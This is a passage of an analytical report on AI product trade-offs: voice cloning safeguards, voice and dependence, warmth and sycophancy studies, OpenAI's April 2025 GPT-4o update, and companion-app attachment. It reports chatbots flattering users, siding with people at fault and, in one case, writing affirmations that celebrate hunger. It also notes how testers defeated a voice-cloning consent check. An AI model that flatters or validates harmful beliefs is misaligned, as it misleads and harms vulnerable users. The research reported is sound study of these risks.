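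Voice cloning is a harder case because customers pay for resemblance to a particular person. OpenAI's Voice Engine can clone a voice from a 15-second sample. The company used it for ChatGPT's voices in September 2023 and two months later sold developers access to six preset voices. In March 2024 it previewed custom voices but limited them to selected customers. The Decoder reported that developers could still use only preset voices with the newer speech models OpenAI released the following year.

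Other companies sold voice cloning to anyone with an account. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked customers to tick a box saying they had the speaker's permission, according to NBC Miami. A customer could therefore take a stranger's voice from a TikTok video and make it say anything. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing an existing recording through a computer. Descript had the best check, which required the speaker to record a specific consent statement. Someone without permission could fake that statement only by first cloning the voice on another service.

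That loophole lets a careless company weaken the safeguards of a careful one. It also allows displacement, since a fraudster whom Descript turns away can use the other service for the whole job.

By autumn 2026 OpenAI offered voice cloning to eligible customers through its sales team, with a check much like Descript's. The speaker must record a fixed sentence saying that they own the voice and consent to its being copied. OpenAI rejects any consent recording that departs from the script or doesn't match the sample to be copied. Each organisation can clone at most 20 voices.

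The consent check is separable for a narrator who wants to clone their own voice, because it takes about a minute and the clone is just as good. It is not separable for the family of someone who has died, or for a patient who has already lost the ability to speak and wants a voice rebuilt from old recordings. A company could make exceptions for them after checking documents, but that would be slow, and fraudsters could forge the documents. Voice cloning therefore does contain a core-value conflict, but it affects a much smaller group than everyone who wants a realistic clone.

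OpenAI also sells a variety of voices without copying anyone. Any developer can now type a description, such as a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch, and receive a new synthetic voice. There is no original speaker, so no one has to record consent. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person or a fictional character and does not allow children's voices. But a patient user could probably describe a celebrity's accent, pitch and rasp without naming them, and OpenAI warns that the voices may not be unique, so another dispute like the one over Sky seems quite possible.

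Since the end of July 2026, supported GPT-Live audio has also carried a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. OpenAI provides a public tool that checks audio files for it. The tool might help a journalist who receives a suspicious recording. It would help much less when a parent answers the phone and hears a child begging for money, because the parent has no file to check and little time to think.

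### Whether a humanlike voice makes people dependent

The further study that OpenAI had promised appeared in March 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each of them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging, expressive voice. They also randomly assigned participants to personal prompts, non-personal prompts or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning signs of excessive or compulsive use.

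In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that voice seemed to lessen loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that the advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. These findings attracted attention, but the team withdrew them in an October 2025 revision, which reports no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. Accounts that still cite the trial as evidence that voice protects or harms people are out of date.

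Participants who chose to spend more time using the chatbot tended to end up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever version they had. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

The null result on voice also has limits. The text and voice groups had about 327 people each, so by a rough calculation the trial could reliably detect only differences of around a fifth of a standard deviation or more, though adjusting for people's starting scores would let it detect smaller ones. It could easily have missed a smaller average effect, or a large effect on a few vulnerable people. Five minutes a day for four weeks is also far less than the use that worries people most. Participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the start, but they all used ChatGPT, so there is no way to tell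 whether it was responsible.

A later experiment provides that missing comparison, though for AI use in general. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people gave up AI for two weeks and 319 carried on as usual. Loneliness fell more among those who gave it up (p = 0.028), and they socialised more. They knew they were abstaining, so some may have made an effort to see friends. The experiment strengthens the case that using chatbots has some causal effect on loneliness, but it doesn't identify which feature causes it.

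The subject of the conversation is one candidate. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, went back to the four-week trial and looked at whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. Overall, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The change depended on the topic that the researchers had assigned:

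| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the larger shift towards AI among people who had them. People who talked about other things for the same four weeks did not shift towards AI. A changed preference is milder than dependence, and most people still wanted human company. Shi and colleagues also found that participants whose chatbot expressed more empathy were more likely to choose AI afterwards, although this finding is only a correlation.

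A small experiment from November 2026 tested a humanlike voice more directly. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 people to diagnose imaginary patients from short descriptions. Participants picked one of three diagnoses, heard a recommendation from an AI symptom checker, and then chose again. The symptom checker had two voices, which used the same script. One was expressive, with audible breaths and the German equivalent of "um", and the other was low and flat.

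Participants rated the expressive voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy, though no more competent, but they were not measurably more likely to follow its advice. They changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed, and the voice did not significantly affect either figure. The estimate of the voice's effect is imprecise, and Röthlingshöfer and colleagues note that listeners found even the expressive voice fairly artificial. Participants also spent only a few minutes on invented patients, which can't show much about attachment. Still, the results suggest that a voice people say they trust more may not change what they do.

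Evidence on the persuasiveness of synthetic speech is mixed. *Disclosure By Design* cites research in which synthetic speech that responded to the user was more persuasive than the same words in writing. But OpenAI found GPT-4o's voice less persuasive than a human's when it tested the effect on political opinions among more than 3,800 Americans. Recordings of the model shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later. OpenAI rated the model's voice a lower persuasion risk than its text.

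People behave differently when they talk to a chatbot aloud. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion study to the four-week trial, found more emotional and social cues in voice use through automated analysis of more than 4 million conversations. But people who wanted company may have been more likely to choose voice. The randomised trial avoided that problem. Hamada and Gu (2026) stress in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* that a more human voice and a change in people's wellbeing must be measured separately.

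The case for a core-value conflict in humanlike voice is weaker than it looked in 2024. Its first premise is that this feature causes the harm, which the one trial large enough to be informative did not support. Limits on long sessions, or on how a chatbot handles personal conversations, might protect users better than a flat voice would. But the trial's participants used an older voice product that waited for silence before it replied, so the result may not apply to software that murmurs encouragement while its user is speaking.

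OpenAI's own tests of GPT-Live repeat the contrast from 2024. In OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company reports that in early testing the model already complied with its rules on voice cloning and impersonation, while emotional reliance was among the areas that needed work. OpenAI then scored the finished model on difficult prompts, where 1 means that every reply was acceptable:

| Test of emotional reliance | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 |
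|---|---|---|
| Prompts from real users | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Artificial prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The fall on real users' prompts was not statistically significant. OpenAI chose prompts that had troubled the older model, so the scores don't describe ordinary conversations. Even so, GPT-Live-1 did worst on emotional reliance among the six categories tested on real prompts. The improvement on artificial prompts suggests that training taught the model to handle obvious cases, but real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous.

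These scores measure replies, so they can't show whether the people who hear them become dependent over the following months. OpenAI says GPT-Live is an assistant and not a companion, according to eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained*, and it has announced long-term monitoring of emotional reliance. Monitoring alone has the same weakness as the data on heavy users. It would be more informative to run an A/B test that gives some users a plainer voice for several months and compares their wellbeing with everyone else's.

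## Warmth and flattery in general chatbots

Most people still type to ChatGPT, so OpenAI also has to decide how warm its written replies should be and how readily they should agree with the user. Agreeing too readily is called sycophancy, and it differs from warmth because it concerns the content of a reply rather than its tone. Someone might skip a close friend's wedding to watch a football match, then ask a chatbot whether that was wrong. A reply that sympathises with the user's guilt but says the friend has good reason to be hurt is warm without being sycophantic. Simply replying that the decision was reasonable would be sycophantic, even though the tone isn't warm.

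If developers can separate warmth from flattery this easily, they can remove the flattery, keep the warmth and avoid a core-value conflict. But if training a model to be warm also makes it flatter people, they may have to give up some warmth to make it honest.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, made warmer copies of five models, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and instructed GPT-4o to make each reply warmer while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained the models on the rewritten replies, and human raters confirmed that the retrained models came across as warmer.

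Both versions of each model answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions was 7.4.

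The gap changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken opinion to the question:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one published example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warmer version offers sympathy and agrees. Upset users, who may most want a warm reply, were also among the most likely to get an incorrect answer here.

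Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and only the smallest model did noticeably worse on a standard test of knowledge. A developer who tested only refusals and knowledge would therefore have missed most of the damage.

The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so retraining on these conversations was not enough to cause the errors. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

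But the rewriting may have changed more than tone. Ibrahim and colleagues counted "validating language" as a feature of warmth, along with empathy and informality. A model that learns to validate people's feelings may learn to validate their beliefs too. The experiment shows that one common way of making a chatbot warm also makes it less accurate, but the researchers don't claim that every way would.

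### Whether warmth can come without the errors

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused most of these declines. This is a different team from the one that studied whom people choose to talk to. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three small models on them, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites.

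Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones. On the three tests that both teams used, which covered general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, scores fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 points with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues think the models became worse at short factual questions because they had been trained on long conversations.

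That doesn't explain why cold training was harmless in the earlier experiment. The results may differ because Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and only models with about 8 billion parameters, which may lose earlier learning more easily. General damage from retraining could then have hidden a smaller effect of warmth.

Their next experiment used 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. Warm training lowered scores on the same three tests by only about half a point on average, but it also added little warmth. On a test of replies to people seeking counselling, scored up to 5, two models gained about 0.1 and the third lost 0.4. In the first experiment, two of the three had gained more than 0.8. Accuracy scores may have fallen so little partly because the models had changed less.

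Warm training still lowered scores on one measure of honesty, by an average of 15 points. The measure tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to. An "adaptive" version, trained to be warm in emotional conversations, firm about users' mistakes and direct about mathematics, gained 2 points on average, although two of the three models lost points. Warm training can apparently leave a model's knowledge intact but make it more likely to contradict its beliefs under pressure.

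Adapting the tone to the question also worked better than constant warmth when Shi and colleagues tested it with prompts. Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm everywhere lowered its general knowledge score from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts produced a higher score than any other instruction. This is close to a separable mitigation, because someone asking for the capital of Australia loses very little if the answer isn't warm. It helps less when someone is grieving and also wrong about the dose of a medicine. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time on a separate test.

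Others have tried to make the training examples less accommodating. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that ordinary warmth training makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Their alternative uses conversations between disagreeable users and assistants that stay warm while calming the situation. It reduced this vulnerability across four models. These examples show a model how to be kind without giving in, which the rewritten conversations probably did much less often.

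### How a few users can change the model for everyone

Companies can shape a chatbot's manner by retraining it on sample replies or by rewarding it for pleasing people. When they use rewards, the result also depends on what those people want.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in conversations with users simulated by a second model. The simulated users' emotional reactions served as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied their share from none to half of all users and kept the rest of the training the same.

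They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in half of the posts. The original model told 34% of these writers that they were not at fault. The figure stayed between 34% and 36% after training with no validation-seekers, and rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-point increase in their share.

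Asking the model for honesty gave almost no protection. Among writers who were at fault, training with validation-seekers raised the approval rate by 13 points for those who made no such request and by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong.

The model might have become worse at recognising fault, or it might have become readier to approve of everyone. Zhang and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with signal-detection theory. Let *H* be the share of blameless writers whom the model approves of, and *F* the share of at-fault writers whom it approves of. Then:

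*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A larger *d′* means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower *c* means it approves of both more readily.

The original model approved of 61% of blameless writers and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives a *d′* (how well it distinguished the two groups) of about 0.69 and a *c* (how strict its standard for approval was) of about 0.07. Increasing the share of validation-seekers from zero to half raised *d′* slightly, by 0.12, but lowered *c* by 0.46, making the model more lenient toward both groups. With these changes, it would approve of about 79% of blameless writers and 50% of at-fault ones.

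The result suggests that developers could reduce flattery without changing the tone, either by changing whose approval counts or by scoring approval of bad conduct separately. The second option looks feasible, because a human annotator found 52 replies that were warm but also named the writer's fault, and automated judges mistook only 7 for approval.

However, the trained models scored close to the original on a standard test of emotional skill, whatever the mix of users, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can become much warmer without flattering people more.

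Making a chatbot less warm might also fail to stop its sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that a model represents three forms of sycophancy separately: accommodation driven by warmth, agreement for social reasons, and yielding to avoid conflict. The ordinary model's internal activity was closest to the third. Removing only the warmth would then leave the most common form in place.

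### What flattery does to people

When a chatbot agrees with a user's factual mistake, the harm comes from giving a wrong answer. In a personal dispute there may be no fact to check, but agreement can still change what the user does next. A chatbot can also take the user's side without repeating anything the user said. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" flatters them by contradicting them.

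*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of flattery in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Reddit readers had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with those writers 51% of the time. The Decoder reported the example of a user who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable", while the top answer on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

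The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with critical replies, flattering ones had these effects:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
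|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest but still clear in the most realistic experiment. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters, compared with 50% for those who had been flattered.

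These percentages compare flattery with disapproval. The experiments had no neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. The experiments also measured intentions right after one conversation, not what happened to the relationship.

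People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted them more. In the live chat, people were 13% more inclined to return to the flattering chatbot for similar questions.

The first experiment varied both tone and content. Participants read a reply that was either warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike, and either flattering or critical. Tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt, their willingness to make amends, their ratings of quality, or their interest in returning. Making a chatbot sound more robotic without changing its judgements would probably have had little effect on these measures.

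In this experiment, both the harm and the appeal came from agreement, which makes flattery a better candidate for a core-value conflict than warmth. But the value people get from flattery is doubtful. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They thought they were getting an impartial opinion, and might not have chosen flattery if they had recognised it. If so, users lose little of value when a developer removes it. The developer may still lose customers, because users rate honest chatbots lower than flattering ones.

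Some people knowingly want comfort. Someone who has just been dumped, for example, may want to spend one evening hearing that it was all the other person's fault. Limiting flattery does conflict with what these users want, though a chatbot can offer a good deal of comfort without saying who was at fault.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had to choose between user ratings and its testers' judgement when it prepared an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the new thumbs-up signal, better use of memory and more recent data.

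OpenAI says that the combined model also scored well on automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model because users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

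The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. The new version praised people and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote lines praising "the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

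By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it added that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year before.

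OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat personality problems as a reason to stop the launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Keeping that promise means sometimes holding back a version that customers prefer.

The earlier GPT-4o was already popular without the worst flattery, so the rollback could remove that flattery without removing the model's appeal. But many people became attached to this earlier version over the following months, so removing the April update did not settle whether GPT-4o itself was too agreeable.

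### What the usage figures had to do with it

OpenAI's account and the November 2025 New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries agree that evidence of users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts, but they emphasise different evidence. OpenAI wrote of users who liked the model, while the employees' accounts included a rise in users returning daily. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests.

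The "Code Orange" of October 2025, which set a target of 5% more daily users, doesn't prove that managers wanted a flattering chatbot, because a company can also raise daily use by making its product more useful. OpenAI told the reporters that people return for that reason. But a team under pressure to reach the target would have little reason to question a change that brought people back, and in April such a change had also made the chatbot more flattering.

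### How GPT-4o came back and was retired

By October 2025 OpenAI had already tried once to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5. It brought GPT-4o back that August because, according to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

OpenAI then tried to offer that warmth in its newer models. It says the complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and were better at creative work. Users could choose a basic style, such as "Friendly", and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm separately.

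On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to developers. It explained that the improvements were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some people, and said that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

The 0.1% figure makes the demand look smaller than it was. It amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If it covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers. Those customers also had to select it themselves, since a newer model was the default. The figure shows that most customers were willing to use something else, but it doesn't measure how much the rest valued GPT-4o.

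The announcement did not give safety as a reason, but The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI officials had found the model's harms hard to contain. Safety concerns and low usage may both have contributed to the decision. A company facing lawsuits that name GPT-4o has a reason to avoid calling the model unsafe, and a model with few remaining users is easier to give up.

If the Journal's report is right, OpenAI tried to keep GPT-4o and make it safe, but fell short. That suggests a real conflict for this model and its devoted users. It doesn't show that warmth caused the conflict, since OpenAI was making the replacements warmer at the same time.

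A warmth setting is better than one manner for everyone, provided it changes only the tone. Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this needs checking, because even an instruction to be warmer can increase errors. The people who turn the warmth up may also be those most easily hurt by agreement. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model approved of at least 96% of simulated users who openly said they wanted validation, whatever they had done, and generally became stricter with everyone else. Letting people choose can therefore protect most users but leave those who ask for reassurance worse off. OpenAI could test for this by asking the same questions at every warmth setting and comparing the verdicts.

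### Other developers and the models of late 2026

Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules of behaviour from February 2025 call for a model that is "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wrote in 2024 of wanting Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. "Engaging" can describe an interesting conversation or one that is hard to leave. OpenAI's rules also discourage sycophancy, but they did not prevent the April update, and only tests can show whether a model behaves as such documents intend.

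Test results for sycophancy are hard to compare because studies use different questions as well as different models. The small Llama model picked the sycophantic answer on Shi and colleagues' forced-choice questions 96% of the time before any extra training. The 11 models tested by Cheng and colleagues sided with Reddit writers who were at fault 51% of the time, and the Qwen model used by Zhang and colleagues did so 34% of the time under a stricter definition.

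Some popular tests also fail to detect the problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave their Qwen models a standard sycophancy test, the scores stayed within about 4 points of the original's, even though the same training had raised approval of at-fault writers by 6 to 25 points. They also examined six publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. When at-fault writers asked for honesty, five of the six approved of them more often than the models they were built from did, and one model's rate rose from 30% to 64%.

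Flattery seems to be getting worse. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Gubailovsky, describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models almost never invent references. Three weaknesses grew, including the tendency to agree with users. A likely reason is that customers complain about invented references but enjoy being flattered, so developers face pressure to fix only the references.

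Knowing more about the user may increase a chatbot's pressure to please. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. Personal information made replies more emotionally attuned to the user, but its effect on independence of judgement depended on the model's role. This is more evidence that tone and content can change independently, and that a test in one role, such as debating, may not predict how the same model behaves as an adviser.

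A broader test suggests that the leading models differ more in the harm they avoid than in the help they give. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The best and worst models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding undesirable behaviour, but only 15.9 points apart on showing desirable behaviour. The models commonly did well at emotional support and poorly at supporting users' own learning and agency. The scores cover far more than sycophancy, but the wide gap in avoiding harm among similarly helpful models suggests that some developers could reduce harm considerably without making their products less helpful.

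OpenAI's newest models have drawn a different complaint. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, Altman posted that the company had more work to do "on making the models nice to work with" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Mowshowitz reports mostly negative reactions to the Astra version and complains that it often misjudges what the user wants. OpenAI could correct this failure of understanding without adding flattery. But if the company relies on users' ratings to decide when the models have become nicer, it will be using the kind of evidence that misled it in April 2025.

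## Emotional attachment in companion apps

Making a companion app less warm would remove much of what it sells, while a less warm assistant can still write emails and fix code. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users who answered similar questions ranked the chatbot below every human relationship.

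Emotional attachment is the core feature of a companion app. If attachment is also what harms people, safety measures that reduce the harm would weaken the main thing the app sells.

### Attachment, reliance and dependence

Psychologists use "attachment" for a bond with someone who provides comfort and security. De Freitas lists four signs of it: people try to stay close to that person, feel distress when separated, turn to them when upset, and draw on their support to go out and do other things. Users of companion apps show the first three fairly clearly, and many grieved when Replika removed erotic role-play. De Freitas considers the evidence for the fourth tentative. Attachment in this sense is ordinary and often good for people.

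Reliance means using a chatbot for help with problems and decisions. Emotional dependence goes further, because the attachment also does harm.

Researchers mostly measure attachment and reliance with questionnaires. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people each week how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. To measure reliance, they asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice. By the last measure, someone who had simply followed a good tip would also count as reliant. To check these self-reports, the researchers let participants choose at the end whether to leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The 44% who said goodbye had reported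 more sadness than the rest (65.6 against 35.9 on a 100-point scale).

Dependence is harder to measure. Fang and colleagues' MIT and OpenAI trial measured emotional dependence and problematic use with questionnaires, which work only if people recognise and admit the problem. Kirk and colleagues borrowed a warning sign from addiction research, a pattern in which people come to want something more while liking it less. That pattern doesn't show whether anything in the person's life has got worse. A fuller measure would also record sleep, time with other people and failed attempts to cut down.

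### A widower and a teenager

Suppose a widower who rarely has visitors tells an AI companion about his day every evening and would be upset to lose it. He is attached to it, but we can't tell whether he is dependent on it without knowing what the chats replace. If they replace television, he has probably lost little. If he has stopped answering his daughter's calls because the chatbot is easier company, he has become dependent, even if he feels happier.

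There is little good evidence about people like him. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants and found no significant fall in loneliness. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.67 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the result is consistent with either a large benefit or serious harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker became less lonely over two months. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. These people chose to use companions,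 and those who were already struggling may have been the most likely to confide in one.

A 15-year-old who talks to an invented character every night and has stopped seeing her friends may be dependent on it. Or her friends may have dropped her first, in which case the character may be a consolation, and taking it away would leave her with no company. Her parents would learn more by reducing her use for a few weeks and watching whether she starts going out again.

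Gault reports that Gallup's 2026 study found a link between loneliness and using AI as a friend. Gallup warned that a one-off survey can't show which came first, and that something else may cause both. Young people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI for companionship. In most countries they tended to rate that companionship as middling, but almost half of Australians with AI friends called it high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

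In the same survey, about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, which suggests that this teenager is unusual. A third of respondents had used AI as a companion. Even if that third included everyone without a strong in-person friendship, almost four in five of them would still have one. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which a third had chosen AI over a person for a serious conversation and 18% had used it to practise social skills. Some of those serious conversations may have replaced a talk with a friend, while others may have been about something the teenager would never have told anyone.

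The widower and the teenager could be using the same app with the same settings. In that case, a company that made its companion colder to protect her would also deprive him of some of its warmth.

### Turning a chatbot's affection up and down

To test whether attachment comes from a chatbot's manner, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warmer and colder versions of one model. They made the versions with a steering vector, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations.

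As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and the other avoiding it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. If *h* stands for the original activations and *v* for the vector, the altered model works with

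*h* + λ*v*

λ is the dose. At 0, the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At +1, it jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have experiences of its own and shows interest in the user's life. At −1, it is formal and impersonal.

Written instructions could produce similar behaviour, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, even when steered more strongly than in the trial.

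The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), with about 400 people on each. They also randomized whether each person discussed emotional topics or UK politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

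The main comparison was between the two warm versions (+0.5 and +1) and the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1), averaged over the month:

| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
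| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because the chatbot's displays of emotion put people off. At −1, where the chatbot was coldest, liking was low, but surprisingly many people still chose to say goodbye. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% at the other doses.

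The AI's warmth had little effect on users' wellbeing. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (such as depression and anxiety) and one for social health (such as loneliness). After a month, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and neither difference was significant. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version, but that effect shrank over the month.

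The topic mattered more. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. People who discussed their feelings every weekday were doing about as well as a separate group who had only one conversation, at the start of the month. Daily emotional conversations therefore seem to have brought no benefit, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the daily and single-conversation studies.

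Memory had little effect on liking or attachment. Even when the versions had no memory, people thought the warm ones remembered them better than the cold ones did. A companion may not need to store much about its users to make them feel known, so a version that forgets might be no easier to give up.

The vector also affects sycophancy, which complicates all of these results. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89% as the dose increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a range wider than the trial's. Some of the liking and attachment may therefore have come from agreement instead of affection.

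### Whether people value what draws them in

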